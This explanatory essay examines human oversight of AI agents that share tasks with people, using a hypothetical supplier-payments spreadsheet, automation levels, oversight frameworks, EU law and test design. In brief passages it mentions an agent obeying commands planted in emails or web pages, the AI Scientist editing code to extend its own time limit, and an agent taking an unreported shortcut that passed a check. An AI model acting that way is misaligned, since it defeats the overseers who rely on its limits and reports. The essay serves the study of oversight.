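# Mixed-initiative AI agents and human oversight during shared tasks

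## What it means for an AI agent to work alongside a person

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions in software to reach a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question about a spreadsheet, an agent can open the spreadsheet, find the row and change the figure. Many agents work out of the person's sight. Others work in the document or window the person has open, at the same time as the person, and some of these start tasks that nobody asked for. It is not obvious how this affects the person's oversight, meaning their ability to notice when the agent goes wrong and correct it in time.

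In a hypothetical case, a finance officer prepares a company's weekly supplier payments in a spreadsheet of 400 rows, with one invoice per row. An agent works in the same sheet, where it matches invoices to purchase orders, fills in missing amounts, updates bank details from suppliers' emails and marks rows as ready to pay. If it gets 2% of the rows wrong, there are 8 bad rows a week. The sheet goes to the bank at four o'clock on Thursday. Until then, correcting a row takes seconds. Afterwards, the officer has to try to recover the money from the supplier or fraudster who received it.

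A proactive agent starts some actions or suggestions without being asked. *Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with a reactive agent, which responds only when the user begins. The study's test system, a planning coach, sent 12 graduate students unprompted messages every morning and evening for two weeks. Mixed initiative is the broader arrangement, in which either the person or the system may start the next step of a shared task. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) characterizes it by control that shifts with context and capability instead of being fixed in advance. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) describes the design problem as deciding who should act, when, and how strongly. How strongly the agent acts affects the officer's chance of catching a mistake. For example, an agent that finds a new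 account number in a supplier's email can highlight the old one, propose the new one, or overwrite the cell.

### One cycle of a computer-use agent

Some agents operate software as a person does, through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, part of the developer documentation for Claude, describes the agent's operating cycle in enough detail to show where a person working at the same screen would or would not fit in.

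The developer's program sends Claude an instruction, and Claude requests a screenshot. Once the program returns it, Claude chooses one of 17 actions, such as clicking, typing, scrolling or zooming in, and gives any position as pixel coordinates in that screenshot. The program performs the action on the machine and sends back the result, which Claude uses to choose the next action. This cycle repeats without input from the user until Claude stops requesting actions or the program reaches its limit on rounds, which is ten in Anthropic's sample code.

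Claude sees the screen in snapshots. After it clicks or types, the program may return only a short acknowledgment such as "OK", without a new screenshot. If the finance officer sorts the sheet between the screenshot and the click, Claude still clicks the same spot, which now shows a different supplier's amount. An agent built into the spreadsheet program avoids misplaced clicks by reading cells directly, but the officer can still change the sheet between the agent's reading and writing.

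Claude can also request several actions at once, such as clicking a field, typing and taking a screenshot. The program runs them in order and stops at the first failure, but typing a correct number into the wrong row does not count as a failure. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot and check the result after every step. Developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions should place the check before each individual action, because one batch can complete a whole operation. Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in web pages or images, against the user's instructions. In the payments example, such a command could be a line in a supplier's email asking for a change of bank account.

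Anthropic's reference setup gives the agent a virtual desktop in its own container, where nobody else moves the mouse. An agent working on the officer's live screen is not isolated in this way.

### Control or delegation

People were arguing about how much a computer should do on its own initiative long before these systems existed. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated the question at two conferences in early 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), a magazine article, contains excerpts from those debates.

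Shneiderman coined the term direct manipulation in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, act in small reversible steps and see the effect within about a tenth of a second. He wanted users to understand the display and predict the system, so that they would take responsibility for what they did with it. One of his demonstrations plotted some 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan. When odd lines appeared in the plot, his team suspected a bug, then clicked on the points and found a group of drug arrests from one county on one day. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate the patterns people notice by eye in this way.

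Maes argued that people had more to keep track of than they could handle, and that past a certain point a person has to delegate. Her software agents learned a user's habits, ran for a long time and took the initiative. One prototype sold second-hand goods, and the owner of a CD could tell it to ask $12, go no lower than $9 and hold out for most of two months. She acknowledged that delegating means giving up some control, and compared it to leaving a car with a mechanic, but she insisted that users "must never feel out of control". She regarded agents and direct manipulation as complementary.

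Shneiderman and Maes ended up agreeing more than their billing as opponents suggests. Shneiderman conceded "half a point": adaptive machinery was fine below the surface, as in a car engine, provided that the controls stayed predictable. Maes attributed much of the remaining disagreement to the users they studied. His were professionals with well-structured data, and hers were untrained users on the early web. The finance officer, a professional whose data sits in rows and columns, is the kind of user Shneiderman studied, and agents have now moved into this kind of work.

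In the printed debate, Maes called Shneiderman's autofocus camera a sort of agent. A note in the margin reports that a colleague took pictures with it during the session, and most came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman discovered this when he went through the slides, too late to retake the pictures. He put some of the blame on the colleague, some on himself for not explaining the camera, and perhaps some on the manufacturer for a design that didn't give adequate feedback.

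Two years later, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed combining the two camps' approaches. His paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* set out twelve principles for coupling automated services with direct manipulation. Several are meant to help users recover from the service's mistakes: users should be able to start or end the service easily and refine what it produces, and a wrong guess should cause little disruption. His test system, LookOut, read incoming email and either waited, asked the user, or opened the calendar, depending on its estimate of how likely the user was to want an appointment. It left its guess on the screen for the user to edit and save.

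### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers were meanwhile using a scale to describe how work is divided between people and computers. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced the scale for remotely operated underwater vehicles. The table gives its ten levels roughly as Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated them in 2000, and illustrates them with the case of a supplier whose bank account seems to have changed.

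| Level | What the computer does | In the payments sheet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help | The officer finds and types the new number |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The agent shows every account number on file |
| 3 | Narrows the list | It shows the two likeliest |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It proposes one number |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It enters the number after a click on "yes" |
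| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It enters the number after 30 seconds unless the officer objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It enters the number and leaves a note |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | It enters the number and keeps a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | It leaves a note only for changes it rates as important |
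| 10 | Decides and acts alone | It enters the number without a report |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for oversight, because an inattentive officer holds up the payments at level 5 but lets the error through at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the person can only repair what the agent has done, and the levels differ in whether the person hears about it.

One number rarely describes a whole agent, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The payments agent might collect invoices and match them to orders without the officer, suggest which rows to pay, and release nothing without approval. Its final stage is at level 5, which is less cautious than it sounds because the officer who approves a row relies on a match the agent made two stages earlier and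 may never have seen the invoice.

Research on automation supplies three more terms:

- Situation awareness is perceiving what is going on, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next.
- The out-of-the-loop performance problem is the slower and poorer response of people who must step in after automation has been doing the work.
- Complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes call for.

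Complacency in this sense is a mismatch between how much a person checks and how often the agent errs, and it does not imply laziness. An officer who spot-checks one row in ten may be checking enough for an agent that errs once a year but far too little for one that errs eight times a week.

### Handing over, working together, working in the background

The levels don't describe what the person is doing while the agent works. The officer might hand over the whole sheet, do something else and review the result. The two might work in the sheet at the same time, with the officer settling disputed invoices while the agent fills in amounts further down. Or the agent might run in the background for weeks, watching the mailbox and updating the sheet when an invoice arrives. With a handover, the officer receives all 8 bad rows at once, mixed in with 392 good ones. In a shared sheet, the officer could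 see each error as the agent makes it, but only if the officer is looking. When the agent runs in the background, the officer may never check the sheet unless the agent prompts a review or one is scheduled.

By late 2026 people could buy agents that took over a task, shared a workspace with them, or worked in the background. People mostly handed work over to coding agents and to agents with their own desktop, such as those Anthropic's toolset supports. In office software, agents joined people in the same workspace. Anthropic's model arrived in Excel's Agent Mode in June (Tech Times, *Claude Now Works Inside Excel*, 2026). The same month, Microsoft added features for finance workers to its own Copilot assistant (Hale, *Microsoft is fuelling up Excel with lots more AI tools*, 2026). An Excel plug-in for SpaceXAI's Grok followed in July (Hale, *SpaceXAI has built a Microsoft Excel Grok plug-in,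 for some reason*, 2026). In October, *The new Microsoft Copilot app is getting the full Office experience* (Hale, 2026) reported that Microsoft was also putting Office into the Copilot app. Background work ranged from recurring jobs that ChatGPT runs at preset times to Claude using a person's computer while they do something else.

A brand name is a poor guide to how a person and an agent work together. *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) presents Microsoft's November range, in which Home, Autopilot, Workspaces and Code all carry the name Copilot. Anyone judging whether a user is in control needs to ask what the agent can change while the user isn't watching.

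### Two expectations

Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, made the case for people and AI working side by side when it previewed a new kind of model in May 2026. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* attributes people's shrinking role to the design of current systems, which push them out "because the interface has no room for them". The company argues that users can seldom specify a job completely and walk away, because they need to clarify and correct as the work proceeds. Current general-purpose models work in turns, taking in no new input while the user is typing or while they generate a reply. This limits how much of the person's knowledge reaches the model and how much of the model's work reaches the person. The company also quotes a rival lab's admission that its model's benefits were less clear in "hands-on-keyboard" use and that long autonomous runs brought out its coding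 ability better. Such results push developers towards designing systems for users to hand over whole tasks.

The company's remedy is a model that alternates between taking in 200 milliseconds of sound, video and text and producing 200 milliseconds of sound and text. It passes longer jobs to a second model in the background, stays in contact with the user, and brings the results into the conversation at a suitable moment. In the company's tests, it took its turn to speak after 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.57 for the fastest rival. This is good evidence that such a model can keep up with a person, but none of the published tests measures whether the person can keep up with the model. In several of the examples, the user instead asks the model to monitor them, by interrupting when they say something wrong or pointing out a bug in their code.

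The opposite expectation is that a partner who acts first turns the person into a spectator. Bainbridge (1983) made an earlier, related argument about industrial automation. Designers set out to replace human control and planning, yet even highly automated systems still need people to supervise them, and the usual design automates the routine work while leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. In a shared spreadsheet, this can happen without anybody deciding it. If the agent fills in the next row before the officer has read the invoice, the officer's job has changed from preparing payments to watching the agent prepare them. A position paper by Kaur and colleagues also argues, without measurements, that early action can alter the surroundings in a way that hides the misunderstanding behind it. For example, once the agent has overwritten the old account number, the officer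 may have nothing to compare the new one with.

People may well enjoy watching an AI agent act on its own. Luo and colleagues had 66 participants solve sliding-block puzzles with an AI helper that moved either at the press of a button or by itself, after a period of inactivity that the participant had set. Performance was about the same in both cases, and participants had a higher opinion of the helper that stepped in by itself. But the helper always played the shortest solution and made no mistakes, so the study shows which helper people liked, not how well they would oversee one.

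If Thinking Machines' diagnosis extends to oversight, an officer who watches the rows of the payments sheet change and can interrupt at any point should catch more of the 8 errors before four o'clock than one who receives a finished sheet. But if Bainbridge's argument extends to office software, working alongside the agent should help little and may even hurt, because the agent sets the pace and the officer has stopped reading invoices. Both could be true of the same officer, who might tell the agent in time to leave a disputed invoice alone but miss a wrong digit in the account number two rows down.

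## What the person must still be able to do, and how to test it

When OpenAI added an "agent mode" to ChatGPT in 2025, it assured users that they were "always in control", because ChatGPT would ask permission before consequential actions and users could interrupt it at any time. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that promises like this focus too much on the moment when the user intervenes. A pause button doesn't help a person who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Before designers choose a layout or an approval scheme, they need a standard that covers what a person must be able to do before pressing the button. Otherwise, they will end up defining control as whatever the product happens to offer.

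### Knowledge, observation, control and intervention

A user gives an agent a goal, the model turns the goal into a plan, and software tools carry out the plan. Passi and Singh call the space between the request and the result the goal-plan-execution gap, and they expect some failures there however good agents become. The user is leaving decisions to the agent as well as work. If the finance officer tells the agent to get the payments sheet ready for Thursday, the agent has to decide whether a supplier's email is reason enough to change a bank account.

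Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into four components:

- Knowledge is a realistic understanding of what the agent can do, how it tends to fail and what its controls do. The officer knows, for instance, that the agent sometimes obeys instructions in a supplier's email.
- Observation is seeing and being able to interpret the agent's steps, sources and assumptions as well as its results. The officer can see which invoice the agent matched to which row.
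- Control is the ability to direct the agent and limit what it may do. The officer can bar it from the column of account numbers.
- Timely intervention is pausing, redirecting, correcting or reversing the agent's work before errors compound. The officer can restore the old account number before four o'clock on Thursday.

A person's ability to intervene depends on control, knowledge and observation. In the agents that Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly supported intervention, and sometimes control, rather than knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

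Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows why a correct result isn't enough. Scientists there asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off, which meant averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the test, and the team found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps. A payments agent that copied last month's amount for each supplier would look just as good until a supplier sent a bill for a different amount. The laboratory's lead researcher also described a fault that arises when data move between one programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one. Every label shifts by one video frame, but the graph still looks plausible. A similar fault in the payments sheet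 would put all 400 correct amounts one row too low.

A person can also lose control without noticing. Passi and Singh cite the AI Scientist, a research agent Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran over a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Likewise, a rule against changing account numbers gives the officer little control if the agent can edit the rule.

The laboratory team let agents run and inspected the results afterwards, rather than watching continuously. The fieldwork is therefore good evidence that people need knowledge and observation, but weaker evidence about how much a person can take in while sharing a screen with an agent.

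### Attention, motive and the people upstream

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, derive a similar standard from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They hold that a person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it (causal power), they know about the risk and the action (epistemic access), they are able to go through with it (self-control), and they want to (fitting intentions).

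Campaigners and diplomats had taken up "meaningful human control" as a principle for autonomous weapons, but designers had no detailed account of what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold that person to account for those effects.

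They illustrate tracking with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It gave the right answers for the wrong reason, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, an agent might mark a row as ready to pay whenever the amount matches the purchase order, while the officer's reason for paying is that a genuine supplier delivered the goods. In most rows the two go together, but a fraudster who copies a real invoice and changes the account number will pass the agent's check.

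| What oversight needs | Passi and Singh | Sterz and colleagues | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding of the system and the situation | Knowledge and observation | Epistemic access | Tracing, though the person who understands may be a designer |
| Power over the outcome | Control and intervention | Causal power | Tracking, though the reasons may be someone else's |
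| Attention and the ability to follow through | A duty of the employer, who must provide time, training and authority | Self-control | No separate condition |
| Willingness to do the job | No separate component | Fitting intentions | No separate condition |

Meaningful human control is a property of the whole system, including the people who build the agent and set its policies. A payments agent could satisfy both conditions because its developers understood it and it followed the finance director's policy, even if the officer using it could not catch any of its errors. The concept therefore helps establish who should answer for a loss, but it is too loose for judging whether a particular user is still in control.

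Sterz and colleagues add two conditions, self-control and good intentions, which a designer could easily overlook because neither appears on the screen. Watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, and oversight then fails for lack of self-control. Intentions can suffer when one person has two roles, as when a recruiter must both invite the best candidates and guard against unfairness in the system that ranks them. The finance officer has a similar conflict if the company judges the job by whether payments go out on time, since every query takes time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the same conditions to job design. It recommends giving the overseer stimulating tasks and autonomy, and notes that designers can make good intentions more likely but can't guarantee them.

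Passi and Singh's four components are the better checklist for a product, because a designer can match each one to a part of the interface. An evaluation of the product in use should also cover the two conditions about the person.

### Four officers

An officer who approves every row has a working control but doesn't use it, so in a week with 8 bad rows, all 8 reach the bank. The remedy depends on why the officer approves everything. If the sheet doesn't show the invoices, the officer lacks observation. If rows arrive faster than anyone can read them, the officer has neither the knowledge nor the time to act. An officer who could check but has stopped trying may satisfy all four of Passi and Singh's components and still fail on self-control or intentions.

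Suppose an officer sees the agent enter a fraudster's account number and presses stop, but the agent finishes its batch and releases the payment anyway. Sterz and colleagues call such a control a pseudo-option. The officer knows enough and can see the problem, but lacks causal power over the agent. However, they also count power over a system's effects. If the officer can phone the bank and block the payment in time, the officer still has oversight, though the faulty stop button is a serious defect. A designer who can't make an agent stop instantly can therefore put a delay between its work and the first irreversible consequence.

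An officer who can stop the agent but doesn't understand it will stop it at the wrong moments, interrupting a correct currency conversion because it looks strange and letting a wrong digit through because it looks ordinary. Stopping can also do damage. If the agent has updated the amounts in ten rows and the account numbers in only six, someone has to know which four rows are half finished. The agent's developer may know, which could satisfy the tracing condition, but the developer isn't in the office when the officer stops the agent.

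Someone who wasn't watching but can undo everything comes closest to meeting the standard. They must be able to correct an error before four o'clock, however long ago the agent made it. This officer passes if they actually review the sheet before then, can use the record to find the 8 bad rows, and can undo single rows. Restoring Monday's version of the sheet would also erase the good rows and the officer's own edits, and people hesitate to use a remedy like that. After four o'clock, the officer can still use undo to restore the spreadsheet, but this won't recover the money.

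### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns part of this standard into law. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the people in charge to:

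- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in such a way that it halts in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

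These duties cover only high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas). The second is AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. An agent that prepares payments to suppliers belongs to neither group, but the same agent in the same spreadsheet program could well come under Article 14 if it ranked job applicants.

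Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved its start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The stated reasons include delays to the technical standards and to the national bodies that will check compliance. The wording of Article 14 did not change. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Machinery will get equivalent requirements through its own regulation.

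Sterz and colleagues, who analysed the text shortly before its adoption in 2024, found that it covered causal power and epistemic access well but included little about fitting intentions. They objected that it mixed very concrete requirements, such as a stop button, with very vague ones, such as a proper understanding of the system's limitations. They also noticed that the list mentions the system's output but never its input. This is a serious gap for the finance officer, who has to read the invoice to find out that the amount is wrong. Article 14 also doesn't set a share of errors that overseers have to catch, so courts will have to decide case by case what "effectively" means.

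### Blame without power

A duty to oversee can harm the person who holds it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technological system rather than a person.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They wrongly concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and one report mentioned only at the end that the plant's design had made it especially hard to control.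 In Passi and Singh's terms, the operators had plenty of control but very poor observation.

Ben Green extends the objection to public policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that the great majority of the evidence suggests people cannot reliably catch the errors of the algorithms they oversee. A rule requiring them to do so creates a false sense of security and makes vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm their systems cause.

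Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. Operators have caught automated errors in some studies, and researchers are learning what helps them do so. They would rather establish what makes oversight effective than give it up. This is fair, but success in another setting doesn't help an officer whose screen hides the invoices.

A second reply is that the person can use the standard as a defence. On Sterz and colleagues' account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also the conditions of moral responsibility, so an officer who lacked any of them was not morally responsible for the missed row, whatever the job description. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that responsibility may trace back to designers, who are obliged to give users a practical way to check whether the system lets them do their duty. People may also sense when their responsibility is nominal.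 In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally linked to a drone crash, than those with one. But a moral argument won't necessarily persuade a manager who is looking for someone to blame, and Sterz and colleagues warn against treating their definition as a legal one.

Passi and Singh divide the duty between builders and employers. Builders should make it possible to inspect and steer the agent's work. Employers should provide time, training and access to the logs, and decide in advance who may halt the agent or contest its output. According to Sterz and colleagues, Green wants evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone makes them responsible for it. That is reasonable, and a company can gather this evidence for its own agent and staff.

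### Testing the officer and the agent together

For the payments agent, a test would use copies of real sheets with no connection to the bank. The people who will do the job should take the test, knowing that some sheets contain planted errors but not which ones. The company should set the pass mark beforehand.

The test begins with officers preparing several sheets without the agent while the tester records their errors and the time they take. Without this baseline, the tester can't tell whether an officer missed a wrong digit because the agent had filled in the row or because people often miss wrong digits.

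The tester then plants known errors, called seeded errors, in the agent's work. They should be about as rare as real ones, so 8 in a sheet of 400 rows, and should include the kinds that matter most: a changed account number, a duplicate invoice, and a correct amount in the wrong row. A catch counts only if the officer corrects the error before the deadline. A higher error rate would give quicker results, but it would also give the officer more reason to be suspicious than the real job does. At the realistic rate, the test is long because estimating a catch rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 seeded errors, or 12 full sheets, and rather more if one officer does several of the sheets.

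Sessions should last as long as the real work and continue over weeks, because a test on an officer's first morning would miss "learned carelessness". Sterz and colleagues cite earlier research on this effect, which can set in when relying on an automated system has had no bad consequences for some time.

To find out what the officer is following, the tester can use the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which the engineer Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. The tester freezes the task at a moment the participant can't predict, blanks the screen, asks a few questions and compares the answers with the true state of the system. For the payments sheet, the questions should cover all three parts of situation awareness:

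- Perceiving: which supplier's row did the agent change last?
- Understanding: why did it change the account number?
- Anticipating: which rows will still need attention at half past three?

Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) reports two studies in which the freezes did not disturb normal behaviour and memory limits were not a problem. Even so, repeated questions can teach an officer what to watch, so the tester should vary them and keep some sheets free of interruptions. Good answers also don't prove that the officer would catch an error, because a person can know which row the agent is on without having read the invoice.

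A forced takeover tests the remaining ability. The tester switches the agent off without warning, preferably mid-batch, and the officer has to finish the sheet by four o'clock. The tester measures the time until the first correct action, the number of half-finished rows the officer finds, and the errors in the final sheet compared with the manual baseline.

Finally, the tester compares the pair with the officer alone and the agent alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) makes this comparison across 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared in tasks that called for a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combinations also tended to gain when the person was the stronger partner and lose when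 the AI was. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before agents that operate a person's software were in common use, so the averages may not apply to such agents, but the comparison is still useful. If the agent alone leaves 8 errors in a sheet and the officer alone leaves 4, a pair that leaves 6 has improved on the agent, but the company would have sent fewer wrong payments if the officer had worked alone.

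### Failing to see an error and failing to object

An officer may have a low catch rate because they can't tell bad rows from good ones, or because they can but are reluctant to object. Signal detection theory separates these two reasons. A hit is an objection to a bad row, and a false alarm is an objection to a good one. The theory assumes that each row gives the officer some impression of wrongness, stronger on average for bad rows, and that the officer objects when the impression passes a threshold. In the standard version, the impressions for good and bad rows follow two normal curves of equal width.

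Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a higher value means more reluctance to object. With z as the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

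Suppose the officer objects to 80% of bad rows and 10% of good rows in the first week, and to 30% of bad rows and 2% of good rows three months later.

| | First week | Three months later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate, and its z | 80%, 0.84 | 30%, −0.52 |
| False-alarm rate, and its z | 10%, −1.28 | 2%, −2.05 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Criterion, c | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Bad rows missed, out of 8 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
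| Good rows queried, out of 392 | 39 | 8 |

The officer has become somewhat worse at telling the rows apart and much less ready to object. The hit rate would have fallen from 80% to 41% if only the criterion had changed, and to 71% if only sensitivity had changed. Reduced readiness to object therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the loss.

Some reluctance to query is sensible when there are 49 good rows for every bad one. How much is sensible depends on the stakes, and the figures show what stakes the officer is acting on. A threshold is optimal when a miss is 49 / *e*^(c × d′) times as bad as a needless query. This ratio is about 31 in the first week and about 7 three months later. If a query takes five minutes, the officer at first treated a missed error as worth more than two and a half hours of work, and later as worth about 35 minutes. That is far too little for a payment to a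 fraudster, and the shortfall is a measure of complacency.

The calculation assumes that the officer looks at every row. Someone who kept all the skill and suspicion of the first week but looked at only three rows in eight would score 30% hits and just under 4% false alarms, and the formulas would again give a higher criterion. The test software should therefore log which invoices the officer opens. An officer who looks but hesitates to object needs an easier way to do so. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report after each override may let errors through that they could have stopped. Making objections easier won't help an officer who has stopped looking, so that problem needs a different remedy. Testers should also pool results across sheets, because catching all 8 errors in one sheet, or none, produces an infinite z.

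### Measures that mislead

Of the easier figures companies usually have, the most tempting is how much in control users feel, but it is a poor guide to whether they catch errors. The feeling does matter for whether people will use an agent at all, and Maes made it a requirement in 1997. The drone experiment suggests that it also responds to whether a person has a real choice. In the worked example, the officer queries 8 good rows a week after three months, down from 39, so the job probably feels smoother and better controlled even though three and a half times as many errors get through.

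Short sessions make the pair look better than it is. If an agent gets 2% of rows wrong, a trial of 50 rows contains one error on average, but 36% of such trials contain none. Participants in those trials would finish with a perfect record whether or not they had been checking.

An approval rate doesn't show whether oversight is good or bad. An officer who rejects exactly the 8 bad rows approves 98% of the sheet, and so does one who rejects 8 good rows and sends all 8 errors to the bank. In the worked example, the approval rate rises from 89% to 97% as oversight gets worse, and a manager who sees only that figure could easily conclude that the agent has improved.

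## Why people miss the errors of a system they are watching

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that checking a machine's work is often harder than doing it. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) points out that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is working, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If the computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors against more exact criteria, the operator can't verify in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, even that judgement is suspect.

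The finance officer has an easier job, because checking a row against its invoice takes perhaps half a minute. But 392 of the 400 rows are right. Bainbridge cited vigilance research from 1950 which found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. At half a minute a row, reading the whole sheet takes three hours and twenty minutes, and a bad row turns up about every 25 minutes. Some plants tried to force attention by making operators log the readings, but people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The officer could likewise tick a box beside each payment without noticing what the row says.

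### Attention moves to other work

Most office workers have other work to do while they watch a screen. The officer has disputed invoices to settle and a phone to answer, and these competing demands can impair monitoring more than boredom does. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, report two experiments in which 40 people operated a flight simulation on a PC. A computer monitored the gauges but sometimes failed to detect a malfunction. Participants who had only the gauges to watch caught these failures very efficiently, however reliable the computer was. When participants also had to steer and manage fuel by hand, those whose computer's reliability stayed constant missed far more failures than those whose computer's reliability varied.

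The good result for undivided attention is consistent with the half-hour limit. The sessions lasted 30 minutes and the gauges often went wrong, whereas the limit applies when little happens.

In a related experiment, a computer took over one of three tasks for ten minutes at a time and occasionally made small slips. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, found that even with only one task handed over, participants reported just 50% of the slips in steering, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management, a complex task. They reported from memory afterwards, so they may have noticed more at the time.

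Automation doesn't always distract the people watching it. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that automation could improve drivers' situation awareness when they had a reason to look for hazards, but reduced it when they took up other tasks. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that studies of partly automated cars disagree about how much drivers look away from the road. The effect depends on how people use the attention that automation frees, and a company that buys a payments agent usually wants the officer to spend that attention on other tasks.

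### Doing the job supplies information

According to Bainbridge, an operator who runs a process by hand keeps in mind the current readings, along with predictions and decisions that will be useful later. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who has only been supervising and must act quickly has very little information to work with.

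The officer loses something similar when the agent starts filling in amounts. To type an amount, the officer had to open the invoice, and so also saw the letterhead, the date and the account number. This worked as a security check, although nobody had designed it as one. With the agent filling in the amounts, the officer no longer has that reason to open the invoice.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure until it is too late to correct. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine in 1985. The autopilot kept the aircraft level by lowering the left wing, which hid the problem from the crew. When the pilot disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and fell 30,000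 feet. In the payments sheet, an agent might find an invoice without an order number and match it to the order with the nearest amount. The officer then sees a completed match instead of a gap to investigate.

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She thought skill mattered to people's self-respect, and that supervising without skill was boring but carried a lot of responsibility.

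### Watching leaves a weaker grasp than choosing

People can keep watching a system but stop understanding what they see. In a 1995 experiment on the out-of-the-loop performance problem, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. They varied how much of the decision participants made, from working unaided to leaving everything to the program. Then the program failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

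In Endsley and Kiris's study, participants with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed. Those who kept an intermediate level of control lost less awareness than those under full automation, who perceived information about as well as before but understood it less. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing.

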